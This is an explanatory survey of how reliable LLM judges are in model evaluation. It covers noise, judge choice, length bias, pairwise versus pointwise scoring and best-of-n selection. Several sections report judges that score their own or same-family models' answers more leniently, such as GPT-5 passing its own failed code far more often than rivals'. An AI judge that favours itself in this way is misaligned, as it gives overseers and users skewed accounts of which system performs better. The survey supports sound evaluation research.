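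Six of the nine judges were current models from two companies. To test how much the choice of judges matters, Anand added a deliberately weak model, an older model, and a second copy of one of the six, accessed through another provider. Anand therefore treats the results from the six current judges as the main ones.

| Items | Ceiling, nine judges | Judges needed | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed |
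|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 25 | 0.798 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 7 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Selected items | 0.746 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 2 | 0.918 | 1 |

"Judges needed" is the number required for a coefficient of 0.8 with 30 items and three runs. With all nine judges, no benchmark's estimated ceiling reaches 0.8. With only the six current judges, every benchmark's does except MT-Bench's, which falls just short and has a 95% interval (0.68 to 0.87) that includes 0.8. A published reliability figure therefore means little without a list of the judges. The Arena-Hard figures are based on only 17 items.

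The judging instructions also matter. Judges using Anand's generic rubric give one overall mark. MT-Bench's own protocol has a different prompt and a scale from 1 to 10, and provides reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. On the same 38 systems, 33 items and eight judges, switching to this protocol raised the systems' share of the variance from 4.8% to 8.4% and the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798, and reduced the number of judges needed from 18 to 3. Because the prompt, scale and reference answers all changed together, the experiment cannot show which of them helped.

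Even with the better protocol, adding items near the ceiling is a poor substitute for adding judges. One judge needs 77 items to reach 0.75, while two judges need 30. One judge needs 209 items to reach 0.78 and can't reach 0.80 with any number of items.

Human raters' scores have a ceiling too. Anand also analysed SummEval, a collection of news summaries by 16 systems, rated by experts and crowd workers. The rater-by-system variance was 0.34 times the system variance for experts and 0.07 to 0.13 times for LLM judges. By the formula above, the ceiling would be about 0.75 for a single expert and about 0.88 to 0.93 for a single LLM judge. The analysis covered one quality on one fairly old task, which Anand thinks probably makes the LLM judges look better than they are.

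### The minimum detectable difference

The relative error also gives the smallest gap between two averages that stands out from the noise. Each average carries its own error, so the variance of their difference is twice the relative error. The *minimum detectable difference* at the 95% level is

1.96 × √(2 × relative error).

In the round-number example, the threshold is 0.69 points with one judge and 50 items, and 0.39 with four judges. This threshold is lenient because if the true difference were exactly 0.69 points, the observed difference would exceed 0.69 only about half the time.

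Anand's data from nine judges imply that when one judge scores 30 items once each, the minimum detectable difference is 0.58 to 1.24 points on a 0-to-5 scale. Ordinary error bars, which ignore the choice of judge, would be 1.3 to 2.8 times too narrow.

Anand compared these thresholds with 60 improvements in pointwise scores claimed in published papers. After conversion to the same scale, the median improvement was 0.28 points, below every threshold. Most of the 60 came from benchmarks that Anand had not measured, but 17 were on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17. All 17 fell below MT-Bench's threshold, which is 0.63 points at 30 items and 0.54 at the full 80.

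The improvements may still be real. The thresholds come from the panel that included a weak judge and an outdated one, which probably inflates them, though MT-Bench's own protocol lowered the figure only from 0.61 to 0.56 on matched data. The formula also assumes that how much a judge favours one system is unrelated to how much it favours the other. Many papers compare a model with a further-trained version of itself, and a judge that favours one probably favours the other, so the real threshold may be lower for these comparisons.

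Readers can seldom check how much of a judge score reflects the system being judged. Anand examined 227 papers that used a judge to compare systems. About 46% reported any uncertainty, and about 20% reported whether the evaluation was run more than once.

The problem is worse when systems have similar scores. Among the top ten systems in Anand's data, those ranked next to each other differed by about 0.01 points on average. A single judge would put such a pair in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, and three judges would do little better.

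### Asking for a preference

In a smaller experiment with pairwise judging, Anand compared each of 12 systems with GPT-4o mini on the same 24 items. Four judges picked the better response in each pair, in both presentation orders. Removing incomplete data left 11 systems. The single-judge ceiling was 0.986, with a 95% interval from 0.934 to 1.000.

Anand concludes that low ceilings are a property of pointwise rubrics, not of LLM judging in general. Pairwise comparison plausibly raises the ceiling, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The pairwise experiment used four judges, not six or nine, and included old, weak models that are easy to tell apart. Without the 2023 models, the ceiling was 0.954 to 0.974, and the lower end of the interval was 0.824, which is above the nine-judge pointwise ceilings but below three of the four that Anand found with current judges.

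Pairwise judging also introduced position bias. The same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first. The advantage varied between systems, reaching 25 points for one of them, so subtracting a constant would not remove it. The median of 53 published improvements in win rate was 7.0 points, and position alone could produce a gain of that size if an evaluation always showed the new system first.

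Showing both orders balances the position effect, but small gains remain hard to detect. With one judge and both orders, the minimum detectable difference was 10.1 points for 500 items and 9.8 for 805, and 70% of the 53 improvements were smaller than the threshold. Most of this threshold comes from the system-by-judge interaction, since the variances in the same experiment imply a threshold of about 9.2 points even with unlimited items. Anand instead attributes the difficulty to the noise in a few hundred either-or verdicts. Adding a second judge would help more than adding items, lowering the threshold for 805 items to 7.1 points.

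A ceiling of 0.986 is compatible with a threshold of nearly ten points because the systems' win rates ranged from 10% to 87%. A judge could rank most of them reliably and still fail to separate two that were five points apart.

### Noise between runs

LLM judges can change their verdict on the same pair of responses. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini to compare the same two responses 50 times on each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on the task, and on 28% of tasks, more than a fifth did. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero cut the rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary evaluations because Yagubyan chose closely matched responses and small judges. Yagubyan also varied the presentation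 order between repeats, so some reversals may reflect position bias.

A majority of 11 verdicts matched the majority of 50 about 95% of the time. But the majority of 50 shows only which response the judge picks more often. If the judge usually picks the worse response, collecting more verdicts makes the majority more consistently wrong.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested newer judges at temperature zero, running each benchmark ten times. The chance that two runs disagreed on a verdict ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on Arena-Hard to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AlpacaEval 2. This measure is stricter than Yagubyan's, since a task whose verdicts split 45 to 5 scores 18% on Ayyagari's measure and 10% on Yagubyan's.

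Most of this noise averages out over a whole benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% of its verdicts between runs, but it placed the same models in its top one, three and five every time. But Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard changed in at least half of the comparisons between runs.

Ayyagari found that the limited number of prompts made the rankings far more uncertain than noise between runs did. With Gemini as judge, six of nine neighbouring pairs on Arena-Hard were too close to rank, and would remain so even if Gemini's verdicts never varied. This is compatible with Anand's advice to add judges before adding items, because Ayyagari's calculation holds the judge fixed. It tests whether Gemini would give the same order on new prompts, while Anand's tests whether another judge would give the same order. When Ayyagari replaced Gemini with Sonnet 4.6, about 13 of the 45 pairs of models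 on Arena-Hard changed order, although a length limit that cut off some answers may have contributed.

Repeats are a poor use of a budget because an extra run reduces only the last term in the formula for relative error, while extra items or judges reduce that term and others. For 120 calls per system on MT-Bench, Anand's best design was 30 items, four judges and one run, and a single run was best at every budget tested. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) likewise found that the choice of judge was most often the largest source of variance, while temperature and further repeats mattered much less. A small pilot with repeats is still worthwhile, because an evaluator cannot measure the noise without one.

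Caching can make that pilot misleading. Some services store the response to each request and return the stored copy when an identical request arrives. Ten "runs" may then be one run copied ten times, and the judge will look perfectly consistent. Anand initially received byte-for-byte copies for 99.8% of the repeats, and detected the caching from the response identifiers. Ayyagari did not block caching. Some verdicts changed, so the service cannot have cached every response, but if it cached some, the true rates of disagreement are higher than the reported ones. Adding a different meaningless string to each request prevents the problem.

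### Rotating the judges

Repeating the scoring or lowering the temperature does not make a judge less severe. Sunkavalli tested several judges at temperatures 0 and 0.7, and each judge's average score moved by at most 9 points out of 1,000, far less than the 219-point spread between judges.

Zhu and colleagues propose rotating responses among a panel of judges, so that each judge marks an equal share of every system's responses. Each response still needs only one judging call. A strict judge then lowers every system's average by the same amount, and if one judge in a panel of five favours a system on average, only a fifth of that preference enters the system's score.

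They tested this against the ranking based on every score from all five judges. With five calls per MT-Bench question, a judge chosen at random ranked a different model first in 51% of repetitions. With 50 calls, the figure was still about half, which is consistent with the single-judge ceiling. Rotation reduced it to 20% with five calls and 0.2% with 50. Having all five judges score every response was less efficient, at 27% and 2.5%, because the same number of calls covered fewer responses.

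The gain from using several judges depends on the benchmark. On MindEval, a set of simulated mental-health support sessions, a single judge ranked a different system first than the panel did in 20% of repetitions, while every method that used several judges matched the panel's first place each time. In both cases the standard is the panel's own average. If all five judges reward the same fault, rotating among them reproduces the error.

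### When the coefficient describes the test

A reliability coefficient is a ratio, so it depends on how much the things being scored differ. If the systems in the round-number example were closer together, with a variance of 0.02 instead of 0.10, the single-judge ceiling would fall from 0.67 to 0.29, even though the judge would be no worse. The minimum detectable difference would stay the same, because its formula does not contain σ²ₛ.

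Other coefficients from educational testing may not measure the judge at all. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten facts. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. Zhu tested KR-20, a standard coefficient for how consistently a set of yes-or-no items ranks answers. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, the judge was wrong on 4.72% of the facts, and its verdicts had a KR-20 of 0.5223. The correct verdicts had a KR-20 of 0.5231.

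A perfect judge would also have scored 0.52, so that figure doesn't measure the judge's reliability. In simulations with the error rate fixed at 4.72%, Zhu raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers vary more in quality. To isolate the judge's contribution, a study needs either correct labels or a design that varies the judge or its instructions.

### Agreement on a shared error

The generalizability coefficient measures whether judges would give similar results again, not whether those results are right. If every judge rewards long answers, systems that write longer answers score higher with all of them. This bias then counts as part of σ²ₛ, the variance between systems, and raises the coefficient.

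Kishore simulated LLM scores and built a length bias into every one. Repeated runs of one judge and prompt agreed at 0.93. Averaging three models and four prompts gave a generalizability coefficient of 0.93 and a correlation of 0.88 with human ratings. None of these figures revealed the bias, which appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between LLM and human scores with the length of each response. In Anand's real data, length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems on the public benchmarks, though some of the longer answers may have been better.

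Adding judges and items can also improve reliability much faster than accuracy. In Anand's analysis of SummEval, going from one judge and ten items to nine judges and 50 items raised the generalizability coefficient from 0.711 to 0.959. The rank correlation with the experts' ordering of the systems rose only from 0.596 to 0.710, and it stopped improving before the numbers of judges and items reached their largest values. Regardless of those numbers, the judges identified the experts' top three systems only 23% to 32% of the time, against 19% by chance.

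In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 marked 60 physics essays six times at temperature zero. Its rankings were fairly consistent from run to run, but their correlation with the human ranking was between −0.07 and 0.26.

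## When judge errors cancel in a comparison and when they reverse it

A judge can misjudge every system and still rank them correctly, provided that it misjudges them all by the same amount. Write T for a system's true average quality on the oracle's scale and e for the judge's average error on that system, so that its average judge score is T + e. Subtracting B's score from A's gives

judged gap = [T(A) − T(B)] + [e(A) − e(B)].

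Here T(A) − T(B) is the true gap, and e(A) − e(B) is the difference between the judge's average errors on the two systems. If the average errors are equal, they cancel and the judged gap equals the true gap. If they favour the worse system by more than the true gap, the judge ranks the two systems in the wrong order.

A judge with large errors can still rank two models correctly, while one with smaller errors can reverse their order. Suppose model A is truly 3 points better than model B. A judge that overrates A by 10 points and B by 11 still puts A ahead by 2. A judge that underrates A by 2 points and overrates B by 2 puts B ahead by 1.

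Adding more prompts does not remove these errors. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about leaderboards, where extra comparisons narrow the interval around a biased estimate without correcting the bias.

### Right-or-wrong verdicts

For pass-or-fail judging, the earlier formula for the expected pass rate rearranges to p = (1 − q₀) + Jθ, where θ is the system's true accuracy, q₀ is the judge's specificity and J is Youden's J. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both systems, subtracting gives

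p(A) − p(B) = J × [θ(A) − θ(B)].

The models stay in the same order whenever J is positive, but the gap between their scores shrinks. With the J of 0.6 from the earlier example, detecting the smaller gap takes roughly 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many prompts.

If a judge has the same error rates for two systems that differ in accuracy, its average error still differs between them. Its scores are biased against the more accurate system relative to the other, which shrinks the measured gap. The difference in average error is 1 − J times the true gap, so it cannot reverse the order while J is positive.

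Unequal error rates can reverse a comparison. In this example, the judge recognises correct answers from both systems equally well but is worse at catching B's mistakes.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 70% | 65% |
| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Specificity | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Correct answers passed, as a share of all answers | 63% | 58.5% |
| Incorrect answers passed, as a share of all answers | 3% | 14% |
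| Pass rate | 66% | 72.5% |
| Average error | −4 points | +7.5 points |

A is 5 points better, but B scores 6.5 points higher because the average errors differ by 11.5 points. The specificity on B is 0.6 here, but any value below about 0.79 would put B ahead. Swapping the two specificities would leave A in front but exaggerate its lead to 13 points.

If each system answers 100 prompts and the verdicts are independent, the judge ranks B first about 84% of the time. With 1,000 prompts, this rises to 99.9%, and a typical 95% interval for B's lead runs from 2.5 to 10.5 points.

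This does not show up in the judge's overall accuracy, which is about 85% across both systems. When two systems perform similarly, the comparison can also depend on very few verdicts. In one experiment in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), changing seven of 600 labels, chosen for the greatest effect, would have erased the direction of the result.

### Judges that score their own answers

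Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured unequal specificity directly. Twelve models answered prompts, then judged their own and one another's answers against lists of requirements a program could check. The prompts came from IFEval, a set of 541 tasks with instructions such as "no commas", and from 177 LiveCodeBench programming problems. For each judge and each model it judged, Pombal and colleagues counted how often the judge passed a requirement that the response had failed. They then divided the judge's rate on its own responses by its average rate on unrelated models' responses.

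On LiveCodeBench, this ratio was about 20 for GPT-5, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen 3 235B. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two were statistically distinguishable from 1.

GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge on LiveCodeBench, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A high ratio may not shift scores much, because the extra passes apply only to requirements that the system fails. For example, if GPT-5's programs passed 90% of the tests, and as a judge it wrongly passed 20% of its own failures but 1% of a rival's, the favouritism would add 1.9 points to its pass rate. That would still be enough to put it ahead of a rival that truly scored a point higher.

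A strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often all 12 judges had assessed them correctly. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, so difficulty doesn't explain most of its ratio. But for another judge, GPT-oss-120B, the ratio was 6.0 overall and only 1.1 among the hardest programs.

They also used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations. No program can check these answers, so they used the majority vote of five LLM judges as the reference. After they subtracted each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points out of 100 and underrated Gemma 3 27B by 2.6, which skewed its comparison of the two by about 7 points. It also overrated Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 2.0 points, so its comparison of itself with Claude was off by less than 3. These figures measure disagreement with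 other models, and physicians might disagree with the whole panel.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's medical answers. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Even models whose answers ranked among the weakest did this.

### Unequal errors without favouritism

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) question how much of the measured self-preference is due to authorship. A judge that gets a question wrong may also fail to recognise the right answer, and may vote for a wrong one whoever wrote it. For questions that the judge had answered worse than a competitor, they replaced its answer with a similarly inferior one from another model and compared the votes. Over 37,448 pairs, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control.

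The remainder varied widely between judges. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Llama 3.1 8B favoured its own wrong answers over other models' wrong answers by 0.3 percentage points, and Llama 3.3 70B by 23.3 points. Most of the models tested were fairly old.

This finding changes the explanation for the bias more than the risk to a comparison. The control uses questions that both models got wrong, but an ordinary evaluation doesn't match questions this way. Suppose model A judges itself against B. It is likely to misjudge answers to the questions it got wrong, and to judge correctly on the questions that only B got wrong. It will then accept more of its own mistakes than of B's, even if it cannot recognise its own writing.

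*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted errors in clinical tasks and found that judges appeared to favour their own model family, but the effect disappeared once the analysis accounted for the type of error. One judge, MedGemma 27B, was particularly weak at catching wrong medication doses. A judge with that weakness will overrate any system that often gets doses wrong, regardless of who built it.

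Authorship can still affect scores when the judge is told about it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models scored sets of story constraints that models had selected from a shared pool, so there was no writing style to recognise. Without labels, the judges did not favour their own selections. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as another model's lowered it, even when the label was false. Hiding the systems' names is therefore an easy precaution, but it does not stop a judge from recognising a system's style.

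### Model families

A judge may also favour models from its own family, but a Qwen judge's preference for Qwen's answers isn't enough to show this, because those answers may be better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with four open-weight families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family judged every pairing of the four on 194 prompts, in both presentation orders, giving 9,312 judgments. No model judged its own answers.

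Awuni and colleagues first compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. By this measure, Qwen looked strongly biased (16 points) and Yi unbiased, but the figures correlated at 0.95 with the families' estimated ability, so they mostly measured quality. The researchers then kept the candidate fixed and changed the judge. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three, while Yi's received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. All four families received more support from their own judge than from the others, with the difference ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

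When one judge on the panel came from the same model family as one of the candidates, 18.5% of pairwise outcomes differed from those of a panel balanced across the four families.

Other studies found no favouritism, or the opposite. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to rescore 32,400 results that a Claude model had originally judged. GPT-4.1 was much more lenient, changing 2,175 verdicts from incorrect to correct and 218 the other way. GPT models gained least from the switch, whereas Claude models should have gained least if the Claude judge had been favouring them.

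*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026) examined a broader kind of kinship, a shared way of generating text. The panel had three autoregressive models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and three diffusion models, which fill in and refine many tokens at once. All six answered 150 prompts and scored every answer from 1 to 10. Relative to the other judges' scores, DiffusionGemma marked other diffusion models down by 0.46 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 marked other autoregressive models down by 0.21. Across the panel, judges still gave their own answers an extra 0.38 points. An evaluator therefore has to measure the direction of a judge's bias as well as its size.

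### Length and style

Length bias may have shrunk since 2023. Norman and colleagues found near-zero correlations between length and verdict, below 0.005 for 17 of their 21 judges. They conclude that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially over two generations of models. Zheng and colleagues' test with padded lists measured something different, so the two results are not a clean before-and-after comparison. A correlation that doesn't control for answer quality can also miss a bias, for instance if the longer answers in a data set are worse.

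A positive correlation between length and judge scores can also mislead. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine LLM judges and trained human raters score 5,364 responses. The judges gave longer responses higher scores, but so did the human raters, and the association effectively vanished once the analysis accounted for the human scores.

Judges differ in how they treat length. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three judges and none in a fourth, Skywork. How a judge treats length may also depend on the rating criterion. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked judges and people to rate how verbose 25 models were. The judges' ratings correlated with word count at 0.87 and the people's at 0.44. If a rubric rewards concision, a judge that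 relies this heavily on word count could penalise a long answer that people would find suitably thorough.

Tone and citations can also change a verdict. Casu and colleagues had judges compare pairs of answers, then compare them again after one answer was given a made-up citation or rewritten in an emotional tone. The judges kept their original verdict only 71% to 72% of the time. When they changed it, they moved away from the answer with the made-up citation in 89% of cases and from the emotional one in 97%. A system that usually writes more emotionally could lose comparisons because of its tone alone.

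### Estimating bias with regression

A regression can estimate several of these biases at once and subtract them from the scores. *Skewed Score* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) proposes a general framework that models each score or preference as a function of the grader's properties, such as whether it is a person or an LLM, and the response's properties, such as its length and which model wrote it. The regressions are Bayesian, so each estimated bias comes with a range of plausible values. All the worked examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but don't show how large the biases are in practice.

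Spiliopoulou and colleagues fitted a regression of this kind to real scores. Leaving out a term for the quality being rated, it is

judge score = α + δ + β × human score + γ × own + λ × family + noise.

The constant α is common to all judges, δ is the judge's severity or leniency, and β is how closely its scores follow the human ones. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the response and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 if a related model wrote it. So γ is the bonus for the judge's own responses over equally good ones from unrelated models. For example, if β is 0.8, γ is 0.25, and α and δ are zero, a judge scores a response with a human score of 0.5 at 0.65 if it wrote the response and at 0.40 if an unrelated model did.

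GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own responses, and the GPT and Claude judges favoured other models from their own families. Llama 3 8B marked its own responses down. Many of the effects were small, but self-preference was about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, which could decide a comparison between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Pairwise verdicts need a different model. The Bradley-Terry model assigns each system an ability and predicts its chance of winning from the difference in abilities. Katoch and colleagues added terms for bias:

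P(A beats B) = σ(a(A) − a(B) + f(A) − f(B) + g + bℓ).

Here a is ability, f is the judge's favour towards a system, g is position bias, ℓ is the standardised difference in length and b is the effect of that difference. The function σ converts the total to a probability, so a total of zero gives 50%.

On MT-Bench data, they estimated a bias of 0.411 towards models from the judge's own family, for which they gave no interval, and a length effect of 0.163 (95% interval 0.058 to 0.268). Between evenly matched systems, the family bias would raise the favoured system's win rate from 50% to about 60%, and one unit of ℓ would raise it to about 54%. The adjusted ranking ordered about one pair in ten differently from the unadjusted one.

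### What the scores can identify without labels

With a single judge, win rates depend on ability and favour only through their sum, a + f. An ability of 1.0 with no favour gives the same win rates as an ability of 0.6 with a favour of 0.4, so collecting more verdicts cannot distinguish the two cases.

This casts doubt on the estimate of 0.411. Katoch and colleagues describe GPT-4 as the judge, although they also report variation between judges. If GPT-4 was the only judge, the data could not have shown how much of the related models' success was due to favouritism. The fitting procedure penalises large values, so it would have picked one estimate from the many that fit the data equally well. The adjustment also raised the estimated abilities of "provider-affiliated" models, whereas removing a bias in their favour should by itself lower them.

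The effect of length is easier to estimate because one system's responses vary in length. Unlabelled verdicts can show that its longer responses win more often, but not whether they are better. If thoroughness is part of quality, adjusting for length removes some real differences in quality along with the bias.

Using several judges, Awuni and colleagues separate a candidate's average support from the extra support that a particular judge gives it. The average still combines the candidate's quality with any error that all the judges share. The extra support is relative, so the Qwen judge's 7.6-point advantage for Qwen could mean that it overrates Qwen, that the other three judges underrate Qwen, or both. Casu and colleagues' regression has the same limitation because its reference is the other judges' average score.

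Human labels can separate output quality from a judge's favouritism. When Awuni and colleagues added them to their analysis, the estimated family effect hardly changed, going from 0.370 to 0.382 in log-odds. This makes a hidden difference in quality less likely, but the two annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs, so the labels could have missed small differences.

Human labels don't remove every ambiguity in measuring self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues warn that if a judge scores long answers higher than people do but writes short ones itself, its length bias can hide its self-preference. Noisy human scores can cause the opposite error. If they don't fully capture the quality of the judge's own responses, the regression may count the missed quality as self-preference.

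The labels also have to cover the systems being compared. Lee and colleagues estimated judges' error rates for one model, Alpaca-13B, using only comparisons that included it. Sensitivity was how often the judge agreed with people who preferred Alpaca's response, and specificity was how often it agreed with those who preferred the opponent's. Correcting one system's scores with error rates measured on another can make the comparison less accurate. In the example with 70% and 65% accuracy, an evaluator who used A's error rates to correct both pass rates would get A's accuracy right but estimate B's at 78%, widening B's false lead from 6.5 points to 8.

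## Scoring responses separately or side by side

A judge's errors also depend on whether it sees one response or two. With pointwise scoring, where the judge scores each response separately, an evaluator can add a new system later without rescoring the old ones. A pairwise judge picks the better of two responses but doesn't indicate how much better it is. Comparing every pair among four responses takes six calls, while scoring each one separately takes four.

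Average scores always put systems in a consistent order, but win rates may not. Suppose a judge ranks three systems A > B > C on one prompt, B > C > A on a second and C > A > B on a third. Then A beats B on two of the three prompts, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so no system is best by win rate even if every ranking is correct.

### Bunched scores and forced verdicts

LLM judges tend to use only a small part of a scale. In *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark in which models propose hypotheses, 95% to 98% of the scores in scientific domains were at least 4 out of 5. Pairwise judging separated the models more clearly but ranked them differently. Kendall's tau between the two rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, was between 0.52 and 0.82 depending on the domain, so the two formats ordered roughly 9% to 24% of model pairs differently. This difference doesn't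 show which format was right.

The scoring format affects the number of ties more than the choice of judge does. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) had three judges assess the same pool of training examples in five formats, including accept-or-reject verdicts, ratings and comparisons. The format determined how many ties the scores contained, even after the analysis accounted for the number of levels in each format.

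A stronger judge can give less useful scores than a weaker one. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested two judges, Flash-Lite and the stronger Flash, on descriptions of simulated landings, using the simulation's reward as ground truth. Flash was 1.4 percentage points more accurate than Flash-Lite at ranking the descriptions but 1.8 points less accurate at scoring them. Flash gave 274 descriptions a 0 and 731 a 9, so about half of the pairs tied on score, compared with 2.7% when it ranked them. When the true rewards were nearly equal, accuracy was close to chance in every format.

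A pairwise judge may be undecided even when it has to pick a winner. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open-weight models on which of two passages better answered a search query, with no ties allowed. People had graded the two passages in each pair differently. Swapping the order of the passages reversed 24% to 45% of the verdicts, which the paper counts as hidden ties. Of the remaining verdicts, 85% to 93% were correct. In about three-quarters of the hidden ties, the model's confidence exceeded 0.95 for both contradictory verdicts, so confidence did little to identify them.

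Yagubyan found a similar mismatch between the two formats. For many questions, the two responses had almost the same average score but the pairwise winner was unstable. A single forced verdict on such a pair looks as decisive as one on a pair with an obvious winner.

### Choosing the best of four responses

Ties are especially harmful in best-of-n selection, in which a system generates several responses to a prompt and a judge picks one to show the user. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, by Eddie Landesberg, tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The four candidate responses to each prompt came from Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark, excluding responses from the system designed to give poor answers.

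Landesberg measured how much of the possible improvement the judge delivered:

recovery = (average label of judge's pick − average label of random pick) / (average label of best response − average label of random pick).

A recovery of 0% means that the judge does no better than chance, and 100% means that it always picks a best response. The judge's scores correlated with the oracle labels at 0.47, a level many teams would accept, but its recovery was only 21.0% (95% interval 18.9% to 23.3%).

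The judge used only about 20 different values on a 0 to 100 scale and gave identical scores to about 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt. When the scores differed, the judge ordered the pair correctly 67.6% of the time. Counting each tie as half right reduces this accuracy to about 55%.

The bunching of scores probably matters more than the number of levels. In a simulation that held the judge's underlying noise fixed, Landesberg found that replacing a continuous scale with 20 levels reduced recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%. Breaking ties also adds little by itself. In a 500-prompt pilot, averaging five scores per response cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but the judge picked the best response only three percentage points more often.

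### Agreement between prompts and within them

A judge can have a high correlation with the oracle without being able to choose between responses. Consider two prompts with two responses each:

| Prompt | Response | Oracle label | Judge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | First | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Easy | Second | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Hard | First | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Hard | Second | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The correlation across all four responses is 0.94 because the judge gives higher scores on the easy prompt. But on both prompts it scores the worse response higher, so the correlation within each prompt is −1.

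To separate the two kinds of agreement, Landesberg writes each score as the average for its prompt plus a deviation from that average, and does the same for the labels. The overall correlation is then

r = √(b_S × b_O) × r_between + √(w_S × w_O) × r_within.

Here r_between is the correlation between the prompt averages of the judge scores (S) and oracle labels (O), and r_within is the correlation between their deviations from those averages. The b terms are the shares of variance in S and O between prompts, and the w terms are the shares within prompts.

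In the 5,000-prompt data, 74% of the variance in judge scores and 81% of the variance in labels lay between prompts. The within-prompt correlation was 0.27. By the formula, within-prompt agreement contributed only about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. The rest came from agreement about which prompts had better responses on average, which cannot help anyone choose among responses to the same prompt.

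If scores and labels are normally distributed and never tie, the share of the possible gain that a judge recovers should equal its within-prompt correlation, so a judge with a correlation of 0.27 should recover 27%. The observed share was 21%, and Landesberg attributes much of the shortfall to ties.

Landesberg suggests that overall correlation may still be appropriate for ranking whole systems. That is doubtful when the systems answer the same prompts, since prompt difficulty then cancels out of the comparison. Ranking systems is still easier than choosing a single response for a user, because errors that don't favour either system average out over thousands of prompts.

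Easy comparisons can also make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added the deliberately unhelpful system to the candidates, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, even though the judge was no better at choosing among the original four.

Five other judges scored 500 of the prompts. Each had a higher correlation overall than within prompts, but recovery varied widely.

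| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 18.6% |

Calibrating these scores did not help with selection. A map that preserves the order of the scores leaves the highest one highest, and on average it lowered recovery by 0.3 percentage points. Adding response length to the map broke some ties and raised recovery by 2.6 points, but it also reduced how often the judges ordered pairs correctly.

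### Whether side-by-side judging recovers the gain

Landesberg then compared the two formats on 7,000 pairs of responses. Side-by-side judging reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 3,662 pairs, the pointwise scores tied but the oracle rated one response higher. The pairwise judge chose a response in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% when the oracle gap was small to 94.1% when it was large. The 7,000 pairs included 500 with the unhelpful system, which made the task somewhat easier.

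These figures depend on where the oracle labels came from. Landesberg's later study reused the labels released with the earlier benchmark. Landesberg and Narayan identify those labels as scores from a particular dated version of GPT-5, and Landesberg names the same version as the judge in the later study. If both descriptions are correct, the later study compared GPT-5's scores with its own earlier ones, so it measured how consistently GPT-5 scores responses. Any mistake GPT-5 made both times would then count as a correct judgment.

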